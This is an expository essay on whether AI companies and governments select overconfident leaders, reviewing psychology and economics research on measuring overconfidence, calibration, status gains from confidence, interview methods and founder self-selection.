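# Do AI companies and governments select overconfident leaders?

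## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence is believing that one's knowledge, ability or chances are better than they are. It does not depend on how loudly a person voices the belief. A chess champion who is very confident of beating a beginner is not overconfident, because the belief is accurate. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1970s, mostly by giving people quizzes and asking how sure they are of their answers. Scholars in other fields have since offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, business failures and stock market bubbles.

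A fairly small number of company heads, board members and government officials decide what happens to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, including whether to release them outside the companies that built them. These people may have reached their posts partly because they are surer than the evidence warrants. Founders have to persuade investors, politicians have to persuade voters, and someone who shows no doubts may be more persuasive than an equally able person who admits to some. If so, the people judging whether a model is safe to release would also tend to miss their own mistakes. But most of the evidence on confidence and power comes from students, managers and politicians, and much less comes from AI companies.

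### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) reviewed the psychological literature in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* and found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different mistakes. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure one is right. For example, researchers may ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

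About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found under the label "overconfidence" dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement (a separate search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles). This makes the studies somewhat less useful for understanding leaders, since a candidate's belief that they would do the job better than the other candidates is a claim about placement.

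A task that increases one of the three forms of overconfidence can reduce another. Moore and Healy had 82 students each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some of medium difficulty and some very hard. On the easy quizzes the students slightly underestimated themselves, scoring 8.86 on average and believing they had scored 8.64. On the hard ones they overestimated themselves, scoring 0.71 and believing they had scored 1.50. Earlier studies had found the reverse pattern when people compare themselves with others. People tend to rank themselves above others on easy tasks, such as driving, and below others on hard ones, such as riding a unicycle.

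Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. Suppose a student expects to get five right on any quiz, and this one is easy, so she and everyone else get nine. She feels that it went well but knows such feelings are unreliable, so she guesses that she got eight. She knows even less about the others, and her best clue is her own result, so she guesses that they got seven. She has underestimated herself by one point and ranked herself a point above people who did just as well. On a quiz where everyone gets one right, the same reasoning might lead her to guess two for herself and three for the others, which is overestimation together with underplacement. To measure overplacement, Moore and Healy take the lead a person believes she has over someone else and subtract the lead she really has. In the easy quiz that gives (8 − 7) − (9 − 9) = 1.

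Running a frontier AI company is hard and new, so if the pattern carried over, the people doing it would overestimate their chances of success without necessarily thinking themselves better than their rivals. That is a large extrapolation, because the result comes from trivia quizzes, and the students paid to take them differ from people who compete for top posts.

The part of the pattern that concerns how people rank themselves against others is less settled. In a 2005 experiment, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let participants vote on whether bonuses should go to the better half in a vocabulary test or depend on the roll of a die. When the test was hard and the money real, most chose the die, apparently because they expected to do worse than the others. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, and nearly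 three quarters chose the test. Some of them said they wanted control over the outcome, which is different from thinking highly of oneself.

Protte also reviews an objection by the economists Benoît and Dubra, who argue that a group in which most people place themselves in the top half may only look overconfident. For example, if 80 of 100 people pass a pass/fail exam, those who pass include everyone in the top half. A person who knows only that she passed therefore has a 50 in 80 chance, or 62.5%, of being in the top half. All 80 can reasonably say that they are probably better than the median, though only 50 of them are. A survey in which most executives rate themselves above average would therefore be very weak evidence of overconfidence by itself.

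### Justified confidence, bluffing, optimism and narcissism

*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) cites a 1982 review which found that people's confidence is usually positively correlated with their later performance, though not strongly. Voters and boards therefore have some reason to take confidence as a sign of competence, but it is a weak sign and easy to fake.

Bluffing differs from overconfidence because bluffers don't believe their own claims. In January 2020 Donald Trump said of the new coronavirus that "we have it totally under control", and in March he told the journalist Bob Woodward privately that he liked playing it down, because he did not want to create a panic. Moore and Bazerman treat this as knowingly misleading the public. Outsiders rarely have a recording like Woodward's to show them what a speaker believes. The distinction can also blur for speakers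 themselves, because people who have talked themselves into a belief are more convincing advocates than people who know they are pretending. Tone of voice is little help in telling the two apart. In one set of experiments that Moore and Bazerman describe, how assertively people spoke was only weakly related to how likely they thought they were to be right.

Optimism is an expectation that things will turn out well, and it can be accurate. When Jeff Bezos was raising money for Amazon, he warned early investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose all of it. *Perfectly Confident Leadership* (Moore, 2021) presents this as a model of confidence without overconfidence, since Bezos was sure the bet was worth making and frank that it would probably fail. Pessimists can also be overconfident. Someone who is 99% certain that AI will end in catastrophe, on evidence that supports 20%, is overprecise.

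Narcissism is a personality trait that combines a grand view of oneself with a strong desire for admiration. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about traits such as enjoying being the centre of attention, and the score doesn't depend on whether a person's judgements are correct. A shy engineer with no wish to be admired can still be far too confident in a safety calculation.

### Calibration and the Brier score

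Amazon's success does not show whether Bezos's 70% estimate of failure was correct, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. A single forecast like this can hardly be proved wrong, so checking a person's accuracy requires many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of all the things to which a calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

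The Brier score is the usual way to score a set of forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 90% every time has seven squared gaps of 0.01 and three of 0.81. These add up to 2.5, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% every time has seven squared gaps of 0.09 and three of 0.49, which add up to 2.1, for a score of 0.21.

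The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance between the 90% that the first forecaster said and the 70% that happened. In general, when a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every event and a fraction *f* of them happen, the score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). Only the first part depends on what the forecaster says, and it is smallest when *p* equals *f*, so the best policy is to state the probability one believes. In this example, someone who claimed no knowledge and said 50% for every event would also score 0.25, the same as the first forecaster, who was 20 points too confident.

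Moore and Healy used a similar rule to pay their students. Before each quiz, the students spread 100% over the eleven possible scores from 0 to 10. They earned $2 if they put all of it on the right score, nothing if they put all of it on a wrong one, and an amount in between if they spread it over several scores. The payment gave them a reason to report what they believed, which an ordinary survey does not do and an interview certainly does not.

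A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which events will happen. If seven of ten events happen, someone who gave each a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished one event from another. Someone who put 100% on the seven that happened and 0% on the other three is equally well calibrated and would score a perfect 0. A board choosing a chief executive wants both calibration and the ability to tell events apart, but it can rarely check either because few candidates have recorded dated predictions with probabilities.

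### Two ways to score a person's overconfidence

The simpler measure is average confidence minus accuracy. In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) showed students 40 blackjack hands and asked them for the correct play in each and how sure they were of it, from 50% (just guessing) to 100%. A student who was 80% sure on average and got 26 of the 40 right (65%) would be overconfident by 15 points.

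Moore and Healy point out that no analysis of answers to questions of this type can separate overestimation from overprecision, because a person who is too sure of an answer also overestimates her performance. About 74% of the overestimation studies they counted used this design.

The second measure is the part of a person's confidence that their accuracy doesn't explain. Researchers fit a line that predicts each person's confidence from how many answers they got right, then measure how far above or below the line each person falls. Stone and colleagues call the result unjustified confidence. In their experiments, it led students to place larger bets and use fewer of the available hints.

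The two measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose that in some group, people who get 40% of answers right say they are 60% sure on average, and people who get 80% right say they are 80% sure. Anna gets 40% right and says she is 60% sure. Ben gets 80% right and says he is 88% sure. Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes Anna overconfident by 20 points and Ben by 8. The second measure compares their confidence with the average for people of the same ability, so Anna scores zero and Ben scores 8. *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence* (Parker and Stone, 2010) uses simulations and three of the researchers' own data sets to show that conclusions about the effects of overconfidence can depend on which measure is used.

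To find out whether more confident people rise faster than equally able but less confident people, researchers need to measure the confidence left over after accounting for ability. If they simply subtract performance from confidence, an apparent effect of overconfidence may really be an effect of low ability. But leftover confidence averages zero across any group by construction, so it cannot show that a whole profession is overconfident. That requires comparing beliefs with facts directly. Chief executives rarely take psychologists' tests, so finance researchers use indirect signs, such as how long an executive holds on to company stock options.

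### Is it a trait?

The idea of selecting overconfident leaders assumes that some people are overconfident in general. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) casts doubt on this. The study gave 381 baseball fans three tasks: predicting games, solving visual puzzles and guessing strangers' weights from photographs. Overestimating oneself on one task only weakly predicted doing so on another, with an average correlation of 0.12 (0 means no link, 1 a perfect one). The average for overplacement was 0.10. Overprecision had a much higher correlation across tasks, 0.68, but four ways of measuring people's certainty about a single task barely agreed with each other. Their average correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with coherent beliefs and a similar amount of random noise.

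Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They find a "core overconfidence" that is common to all three forms, lasts over long periods, and is associated with narcissism. The two teams seem to disagree less about the raw numbers than about how to interpret them. Lawson and colleagues accept that single measures of overconfidence tend to correlate only modestly, but they analyse many measures of the same person together, which partly cancels out the noise in each one. Li and colleagues concede that their single-question measures were noisy.

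If overconfidence is a general trait, a board that hires someone who oversold himself in the interview has probably also hired someone who will put too much trust in a small set of safety tests. If it is not, the board may have hired someone whose overconfidence is limited to interviews, and the pressures of the job would matter more than who holds it.

### Four claims

People can become leaders through emergence or selection. In leader emergence, a group comes to treat someone as its leader without formally choosing them, as when a committee starts deferring to whoever speaks first. In leader selection, a panel, board, electorate or appointing official makes a formal choice, often with a CV or record to consult. Evidence about emergence may not apply to selection, because people making a formal choice at least have the chance to look past a candidate's manner.

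The suspicion that AI companies and governments select overconfident leaders consists of four claims, each of which could be false even if the ones before it are true. The weakest is that confidence helps people become leaders, which could be true and harmless if the confident people are also the able ones.

To show that selection favors overconfidence and not just justified confidence, we have to compare people of equal ability. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports in its first three studies that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, but these groups were not boards or electorates.

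The success of overconfident people does not show that well-calibrated people lose out, because an organisation might promote both and pass over people who are neither. Testing whether well-calibrated people lose out requires scored forecasts from people whose careers researchers can also trace.

The last claim is that overconfidence makes decisions about AI worse. This requires that the overconfident person has real power over a release, that nobody can overrule a bad decision, and that the person's mistake is to underestimate the danger. A chief executive who is far too sure that a model is dangerous will not release it.

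## How observers mistake confidence for competence

A candidate for a leadership post may overestimate her own ability. Her confidence leads her to talk more, stay calm and give firm answers, as a more capable person would. The people choosing a leader cannot see her ability directly, so they infer it from her behaviour and rank her above an equally able candidate who judges his own ability accurately.

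Psychologists call this the status-enhancement theory of overconfidence, where status means the respect and influence a person has in a group. The theory also offers an explanation for why people hold flattering beliefs about themselves. Earlier explanations were that such beliefs protect self-esteem, improve mood and keep people trying. The newer theory adds that they change how other people treat the person who holds them.

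### A sincere mistake

People who knowingly exaggerate tend to show signs of it, and observers who notice judge them less favorably. *Playing the trump card* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2019) argues that people who sincerely overrate themselves show no such signs. To test whether overconfident people are sincere, the researchers gave 127 students a general knowledge quiz and offered half of them money for matching their stated confidence to their results. The money gave anyone who was bluffing a reason to stop, but the paid students were about as overconfident as the unpaid ones. This fits sincere belief, although with roughly 60 students in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

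The team used the same quiz to measure overconfidence in its research on how people choose leaders. The quiz has 24 questions, such as how many days a hen needs to incubate an egg, each with three possible answers. For every answer, people state how sure they are, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Like Stone and colleagues, Ronay and colleagues score overconfidence as the confidence that accuracy does not explain, and they call this a measure of overprecision. Moore and Healy's objection to this type of quiz applies here too.

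### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the 1950s to describe how people use cues to judge something they cannot observe. A recruiter who wants to know how well a candidate will lead can observe only cues such as posture, fluency and the firmness of the answers.

The accuracy of the judgement depends on cue validity, which is how closely a cue tracks the hidden quality, and cue utilisation, which is how heavily the observer relies on that cue. Suppose that how much candidates talk has a correlation of 0.2 with their ability and 0.7 with the panel's rating of their ability. If talking is the only thing that connects ability to the rating, the correlation between the two is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. Even a panel that rated candidates entirely by how much they talked would reach 0.2 at best.

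Overconfidence weakens the link between a candidate's manner and ability. A calm manner and firm answers express what candidates believe about themselves, so the less accurate these beliefs are, the less the manner indicates about ability. The panel may be using a reasonable cue and still make a mistake because the candidate has misjudged their own ability.

Sensible discounting only partly solves the problem. Suppose a panel knows how able each candidate thinks they are, on a scale where average ability is 50. If people's errors about themselves average out to zero and vary as much as their real abilities do, the panel's best estimate is halfway between 50 and the candidate's self-assessment. These estimates are right on average, but they still favor overconfident candidates. For example, if two candidates both have an ability of 60, and one knows it while the other thinks she is an 80,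 the panel credits him with 55 and her with 65. She would also beat a candidate with an ability of 70 who judged himself correctly, because the panel would credit him with only 60.

To do better, the panel needs a second source of information, such as a test score or a record of past results. Measuring how much this information helps is therefore a good way to test how far the problem extends.

### Pairs, project groups and videos

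The main experiments behind the theory appear in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. In the first, 76 students worked in pairs to place US cities on a map. Few people know exactly where they have gone wrong on such a task, and they can judge a partner by little except how sure the partner seems. Students who were more confident than their accuracy justified had higher status in their pairs.

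A pair that meets once might be easy to fool, so the researchers also studied student project groups that worked together for a semester. They gave the students a list of historical names, events and books, some of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. They treated claiming to know invented items as a sign of overconfidence. Students who did this more often had higher status in their groups at the end of the semester, even though their teammates had months to find out how much they knew, if perhaps not about the subjects on the list.

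Overconfident people might differ from others in other ways, such as being more outgoing, and those differences could explain their higher status. The first three studies therefore included both an experiment and observations of existing differences in overconfidence, and overconfidence led to higher status in both.

In the fourth study, Anderson and colleagues used video recordings and the lens model to find out how overconfident people behave. Overconfident people spoke more often, gave more answers and seemed calm and relaxed, and observers took this behaviour for competence. The last two studies tested whether wanting status makes people overconfident. People with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident, and inducing that desire also increased overconfidence. If this carries over to careers, the people who most want a top post would already be more overconfident than others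 before anyone selects them.

These findings are at most about who emerges as a leader, although status in a group and leadership of it are closely related. Selection panels put candidates under more stress than classmates do, which might expose overconfident candidates or give them an extra advantage.

### Candidates for a real post

Ronay and colleagues studied formal selection at a large recruitment consultancy in the Netherlands. Their sample was the 76 candidates the consultancy assessed for a leadership position over six months. The candidates' average age was about 35, and half already held a leadership post. Each spent a day on a role-play, one or two interviews, a personality questionnaire and a test of cognitive ability. One of 12 consultants interviewed each candidate and scored them at the end of the day. The candidates then took the general knowledge quiz, knowing that the consultants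 would not see the results.

The consultants chose what to score from a list of 104 qualities, so they did not score every candidate on the same ones. The researchers sorted these qualities into eight competencies and compared the scores with how overconfident the candidates were on the quiz.

| Competency | Candidates scored | Correlation with overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading and deciding | 57 | 0.27 |
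| Supporting and cooperating | 44 | −0.10 |
| Interacting and presenting | 42 | 0.07 |
| Analysing and interpreting | 22 | −0.05 |
| Creating and conceptualising | 17 | 0.31 |
| Organising and executing | 44 | −0.33 |
| Adapting and coping | 43 | 0.34 |
| Enterprising and performing | 49 | 0.11 |
| Average of all scores | 71 | 0.05 |

Overconfident candidates scored higher on leading and deciding, the competency closest to leadership, and on adapting and coping. They scored lower on organising and executing. The other five of the eight correlations were small enough that they could be due to chance. The paper gives two values for each positive correlation. The higher values, in its running text, are 0.35 for leading and deciding and 0.47 for adapting and coping. Overconfidence would account for about 12% of the variation in candidates' leadership scores if the correlation were 0.35, and about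 7% if it were the lower value, 0.27.

Overconfidence had almost no relationship with the overall score. Ronay and colleagues write that it predicted the consultants' hiring recommendations, but they measured competency scores and do not report who got the job. Overconfidence would have helped a candidate a little if the consultancy's client cared mostly about leading and deciding, but it would have made almost no difference if the client went by the overall score.

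The consultants could not tell who was overconfident. The researchers asked them whether each candidate overestimated his or her own performance, and their answers had almost no correlation with the quiz results (−0.03). The consultants suspected 33 of the 76 candidates of overconfidence. According to the quiz, 23 of those 33 (70%) were overconfident, compared with 58 of all 76 (76%), so picking names at random would have worked slightly better. Still, the candidates they suspected tended to get lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.28).

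The consultants may have failed only because they were judging whether candidates overrated their work, while the quiz measured certainty about such things as hens' eggs. Li and colleagues found that people who overestimate themselves on one task are only slightly more likely to do so on another, so the consultants may have been right about how candidates saw their jobs.

Candidates who already held a leadership post were hardly more overconfident on the quiz than the others. The correlation was 0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 76. The difference would probably have been larger if earlier employers had strongly favoured overconfident people, or if holding power had made the leaders overconfident.

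### Job talks and silent clips

Ronay and colleagues brought 140 Dutch students into a laboratory to study why overconfident candidates did better on leadership, which the field study could not show. Each student had ten minutes to prepare a five-minute talk on why they were the best candidate for a hypothetical leadership job. Two research assistants who did not know what the study was about watched the talks and rated both what the students said and how they carried themselves.

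Overconfident students' talks were not rated reliably higher overall, or for structure, clarity or persuasiveness. The students did score slightly higher on body language, especially eye contact, gestures and use of the space. A student whose overconfidence was one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average scored 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale. This is what one would expect if overconfidence affected students' manner but not the substance of their talks. However, the effect is small, and several other tests found none.

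The proposed explanation is that overconfidence protects people against stress. The students reported their mood before and after the talk, and their positive feelings fell from 3.09 to 2.83 on average. The drop was smaller in overconfident students, by about a third of the average drop for each standard deviation of overconfidence. But a student whose talk had gone well would also feel better afterwards. Ronay and colleagues ran several statistical checks on this problem and advise caution about the explanation, because their method could not separate the effect of mood on performance from the effect of performance on mood.

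The students also rated their own talks lower than the panel did, at 2.69 on average compared with 3.51. Those who were more overconfident on the trivia quiz were less self-critical, but the group as a whole overrated itself on the quiz and then underrated itself in front of the panel. The researchers suggest that people tone down their self-praise when others are watching, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that they are unaware of inflating it.

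The next experiment gave judges a second source of information, which a panel needs according to the lens model. The researchers took the first 30 seconds of 120 of the students' recorded talks and removed the sound. They paired each clip once with a fictional CV written to look strong and once with one written to look weak, and asked 725 people recruited online to judge the candidates' suitability for a leadership job.

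The CV affected suitability ratings much more than overconfidence did. Candidates with a strong CV averaged 4.92 out of 6, and those with a weak one averaged 3.58. Each standard deviation of overconfidence raised the rating by 0.07 points for candidates with a strong CV and by 0.11 for those with a weak one, a difference that could easily be chance. If a clearly overconfident student and a clearly underconfident one were two standard deviations apart, their ratings would differ by 0.14 to 0.22 points, which is between a tenth and a sixth of the difference between strong and weak CVs.

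Overconfidence could still matter in the choice of top leaders. The weak and strong CVs in the experiment differed greatly, but the finalists for a chief executive's job have usually all had impressive careers. When their records are close, a slightly more confident manner could decide who is chosen. Neither the experiment nor the field study tested this directly.

In this experiment, the researchers varied the CV but not the students' overconfidence, which was associated with other differences. The more overconfident students were somewhat older, for example. An outgoing student might both overrate her knowledge and come across well on video, and the study could not distinguish this from an effect of overconfidence itself.

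Unlike the consultants, the online judges seemed able to detect overconfidence to a small degree, but they also gave higher suitability ratings to the students they rated as more overconfident. The rating scale probably explains this. It ran from "extremely underconfident" to "extremely overconfident", and the average student scored between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 7, slightly on the underconfident side of the middle. A higher score therefore often meant that a student seemed less timid rather than overconfident.

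The other two studies in the paper concern voters. The three on job candidates suggest that overconfidence gives a small advantage in impressions of leadership, and that ordinary observers do not reliably detect it. The samples are small, the researchers observed no actual hiring decisions, and the only measure of candidates' overconfidence was one trivia questionnaire.

### When the truth comes out

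In the map task and the job talks, nobody learned how good the overconfident people really were. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), a follow-up by three of the four researchers behind the original theory, tested what happens when groups find out. If groups demoted overconfident people after learning the truth, those people might lose more status than their confidence had gained them. In three studies, group members learned how well their overconfident colleagues had really done, but they did not react negatively and still viewed them positively.

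Research on advisers and witnesses suggests that observers don't always reward confidence. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in 2007 that a mistake in testimony damages a witness's credibility more if she was confident about the detail she got wrong. After an error, a hesitant witness can even seem more credible than a confident one. People seem to be judging calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy. A witness who was unsure about the detail she got wrong has shown that she knows when to doubt herself.

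In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that when people could see how accurate an adviser had been, confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who turned out to be wrong were rated low on credibility. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's track record if the adviser was more confident.

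Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people were judging. People listen to an adviser or a witness for accurate information, so an error undermines their reason for listening. A member of a group can be wrong about a quiz and still be good company, energetic or useful for getting decisions made. Leaders are somewhere in between. Their followers want sound judgement but also direction and reassurance, which a confident leader may still provide after making a mistake.

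How people express confidence also matters. In 2019, Tenney and other colleagues, including Moore and Anderson, compared people who expressed overconfidence in words with people who showed it only in their manner. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. Once observers learned how they had performed, those who had made explicit claims fell below the cautious people, but those who had only looked confident stayed ahead, since observers had no explicit claim to hold against them.

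This suggests that overconfidence is safest for leaders who avoid claims that others can check. "We take safety extremely seriously and I feel very good about where we are" conveys as much assurance as "there is less than a 1% chance that this model will help anyone build a weapon", but no later event would contradict the first statement. The two sets of findings could therefore both be true, because people are punished for specific claims that turn out to be false, and much of what makes people look like leaders doesn't involve specific claims.

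The advantage of overconfidence may fade over time, even without a dramatic failure. Studies of narcissism, a related but different trait, find that narcissists are most likely to emerge as leaders while a team is forming. But overconfident students kept their status over a whole semester. Boards often appoint a chief executive after a few meetings, then work with that person for years.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

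Listeners may not want certainty for its own sake, which matters because a calibrated candidate would otherwise have to choose between honesty and the job. In 11 studies published in 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave people advice about uncertain events, then asked them to make forecasts and rate the advice. As in earlier research, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a numerical probability, a range of outcomes or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

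Expressing uncertainty about an outcome is different from expressing doubt about oneself. A candidate who tells a board "I put this at 60%, and here is what would change my mind" is uncertain about the outcome but confident in the analysis, as Bezos was when he warned Amazon's first investors. A candidate who says "I really don't know" may hold the same belief but come across much worse.

This weakens the case that selection must drive out well-calibrated people, who can sound confident without claiming too much if they have learned to speak this way. It does not remove the advantage of overconfident candidates altogether, because the people in these studies judged advice about one event and did not choose a leader. An overconfident rival can also state a probability confidently, and can state a more favorable one than the evidence supports.

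### What interviews and tests change

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression. Many recruiters know that this method has a poor record but still value it because they feel it lets them pick up on what candidates leave unsaid. Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid reported in 2016 that recruiters who had both standardised test scores and an unstructured interview were more overconfident in their predictions of job success than recruiters who had only the test scores. The interview increased their confidence but not their accuracy. A panel choosing a leader can therefore be overconfident about its choice, whether or not the candidate is overconfident.

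In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions about the job, and the interviewers score each answer on a scale written beforehand. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues used decades of hiring studies to re-estimate how well various selection methods predict later performance. They found a correlation with performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These estimates cover many kinds of jobs, so they are limited evidence about chief executives in particular, and they don't measure overconfidence. Structured interviews make panels rely less on general impressions, but a candidate can still give a wrong answer confidently, and the scorers have to know enough to notice.

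Scored tests and work samples help more because a confident manner doesn't raise the score. Ronay and colleagues recommend selecting leaders through exercises in which candidates demonstrate what they know and can do. Their field study gives this weak support. The consultancy used a cognitive test and a role-play alongside its interviews, and overconfident candidates had no advantage in its overall scores, but the study had no comparison group of candidates who were only interviewed.

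They also suggest adding a quiz like theirs to the selection procedure, since it takes only a few minutes, but this is harder to defend. Their candidates understood that the quiz would not count. If it did, applicants would soon hear that they could pass by writing lower percentages. The students whom the team paid to be accurate failed to correct their overconfidence, but nobody had coached them. A low score would also identify someone who is too sure about trivia, who may or may not be too sure about a company's strategy.

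A better test would use the candidate's own field. A board could ask each finalist for probabilities on 50 questions about the industry that will resolve within a few months, or check the finalist's past predictions. Either would show calibration on matters closer to the job, though few boards would want to wait months for the answers, and a few dozen questions give only a rough estimate.

### Why AI strategy is a hard case

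Observers correct their first impression of a confident person when they learn of a specific error soon and easily enough to hold it against that person. Some claims by leaders of AI companies can be checked this quickly and easily. Everyone can see whether a model came out on the promised date, and investors can see whether customers are paying for it. If the laboratory research on advisers applies to these leaders, those who are repeatedly wrong about such things should lose credibility.

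Observers can seldom check the claims that matter most for safety against results. A chief executive may be sure that a method for controlling today's models will also work on much more capable ones, but nobody can check until those models exist. He may be sure that a less careful competitor would have done more harm if his company had waited, but nobody will ever observe that alternative. Success is also hard to trace to one person's judgement when thousands of people and a great deal of money contributed to it.

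Feedback about rare accidents can even favour the wrong person. Suppose one executive puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% per model release, another puts it at 5%, and she is right. Ten releases will pass without an accident about 60% of the time. His estimate implies about 90%, so ten releases without an accident fit his view better than hers. A board that initially trusted the two equally would then have reason to think it 60% likely that he was the better judge. An accident on the eleventh release would give the board reason to trust her more, since she had thought an accident five times as likely as he had, but this correction would come only after the accident.

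## Who seeks to lead, and how AI companies got their heads

A panel can only choose among the people who apply. People who overestimate their ability will apply for posts, or start companies, that equally able people with an accurate view of themselves would not. Economists call this self-selection. If it is strong, the candidates will be overconfident on average even if the people choosing among them ignore confidence. It matters especially for AI companies, because most of their heads founded the company instead of being hired to run it.

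### Betting on one's own skill

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, turned the decision to start a business into a game. Each player started with $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms, without knowing what the others would do. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out kept their money. If nine people entered a market with room for four, the four winners shared $50 and the five losers lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group gained nothing.

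Chance decided the ranks in half of the rounds, and skill decided them in the rest. In most sessions, skill was measured by a quiz about sports and current events. More players entered when skill decided the ranks. A general taste for gambling could not explain this difference, because the same people played both kinds of round. Players also predicted how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these predictions that overconfidence mattered more than underestimating the number of entrants.

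Entry was highest when players had known before signing up that their earnings would depend on skill. People who thought they were good at trivia signed up, and they seem to have forgotten that the other players had signed up for the same reason. The founder of an AI company could make the same mistake, since rival founders are also used to outperforming the people around them.

The result may not be robust. Six of the eight original sessions had only male players. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. They found only very weak signs of extra entry when skill determined players' ranks, and self-selection reduced entry. The women who had signed up for a skill contest did worse on the sports quiz than the men and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, which replaced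 the quiz with adding up numbers, neither skill-based ranking nor self-selection affected entry.

People may also enter contests of skill for reasons other than overconfidence. In the experiment behind *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, overconfidence increased entry only in markets where skill decided the outcome, but people at every level of confidence were more willing to accept unknown odds when the result depended on their own skill. Similarly, some of Protte's participants said they chose a test over a die because they wanted control. A founder might know the odds are poor and still prefer a gamble that depends on her own work.

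### Who wants the leader's role

*Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions* (Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom, 2024) looked more directly at who wants to lead. In the first of four studies, 155 American online workers took the same trivia quiz that Ronay and colleagues had given to job candidates. The researchers then told the workers that the study was over and invited them to apply to lead five-person teams in fictitious later studies. Leaders would earn double pay, but applicants would first have to spend 30 minutes on selection tests, and only the 5% who succeeded would be paid for that time. At those odds, an average applicant would do about ten hours of tests for each success, so applying made sense mainly for people who thought they were well above average.

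Fifty-five people applied. Their confidence on the quiz exceeded their accuracy by 13 points on average, compared with 4 points for those who declined. A panel that picked an applicant at random would therefore have appointed someone overconfident by 13 points on average, against an average of 7 for the whole group.

Some applicants may have wanted the money or been optimistic about their chances. The second study therefore dropped the extra pay and the selection tests and asked 156 other workers how much they would prefer leading a team to being an ordinary member. The correlation between overconfidence and wanting to lead was 0.30. Mayoral and colleagues think that overconfident people seek high positions to confirm their flattering view of themselves, and found that such people were more likely to say that the leader's role reflected their abilities. But answers to that question correlated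 at 0.82 with answers about wanting the role, so the two questions may have measured nearly the same thing.

The other two studies were about how overconfident people try to rise. Psychologists distinguish dominance, or gaining rank by force, intimidation or control over resources, from prestige, or gaining it because others respect one's skill. In the third study, 165 people imagined leading a team of four that had earned a $4,000 bonus and decided how much to keep. They kept $1,365 on average, compared with an equal share of $1,000. People who were one standard deviation more overconfident kept about $227 more. More overconfident people also slightly preferred companies that concentrate power at the top, but no real money or job depended on either answer.

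The fourth study surveyed 205 employees and their direct supervisors. Overconfident employees described themselves as slightly more dominant (a correlation of about 0.13) but no more prestigious, and their supervisors generally did not see them as more dominant. The supervisors also predicted where each employee would stand in five to ten years on a ten-step ladder of social standing, and overconfidence had no direct relationship with these predictions. Mayoral and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which overconfident people are more dominant and dominant people are expected to rise further, but it is tiny. An employee who was 20 points more overconfident would be predicted to stand about a fiftieth of a step higher.

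These studies are better evidence that overconfident people want to lead than that they get ahead inside an organisation. They measured overconfidence only once, using trivia questions, and did not vary it, so they cannot show that it causes ambition.

### Founders and their investors

Founders are hopeful about their own companies. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners in the United States and reported in 1988 that 81% gave their business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and a third gave it 10 in 10. The owners were less hopeful about other businesses like their own. About half of new American businesses close within five years, though some of their owners sell or leave for something better. The owners surveyed had already committed to their businesses, which makes doubts harder to admit.

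Founders can be overconfident as a group even if people in general are not. Suppose 100 people would each have a 50% chance of success if they started a company, but half estimate it at 70% and half at 30%. Their average estimate is correct. But if only the people who say 70% start companies, every founder is overconfident by 20 points. Unless overconfidence is a general trait, which researchers dispute, these founders may have misjudged only their chance of success.

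Investors then decide which founders get money. Allen Hu and Song Ma used machine learning to analyse video pitches that startups had sent to accelerators, which are programmes that give young companies training and a little money. Founders who came across as more positive and passionate were more likely to get funding, but their companies went on to do worse than other funded companies. This is the pattern we would expect if investors gave too much weight to manner, though a positive manner is not the same as overconfidence.

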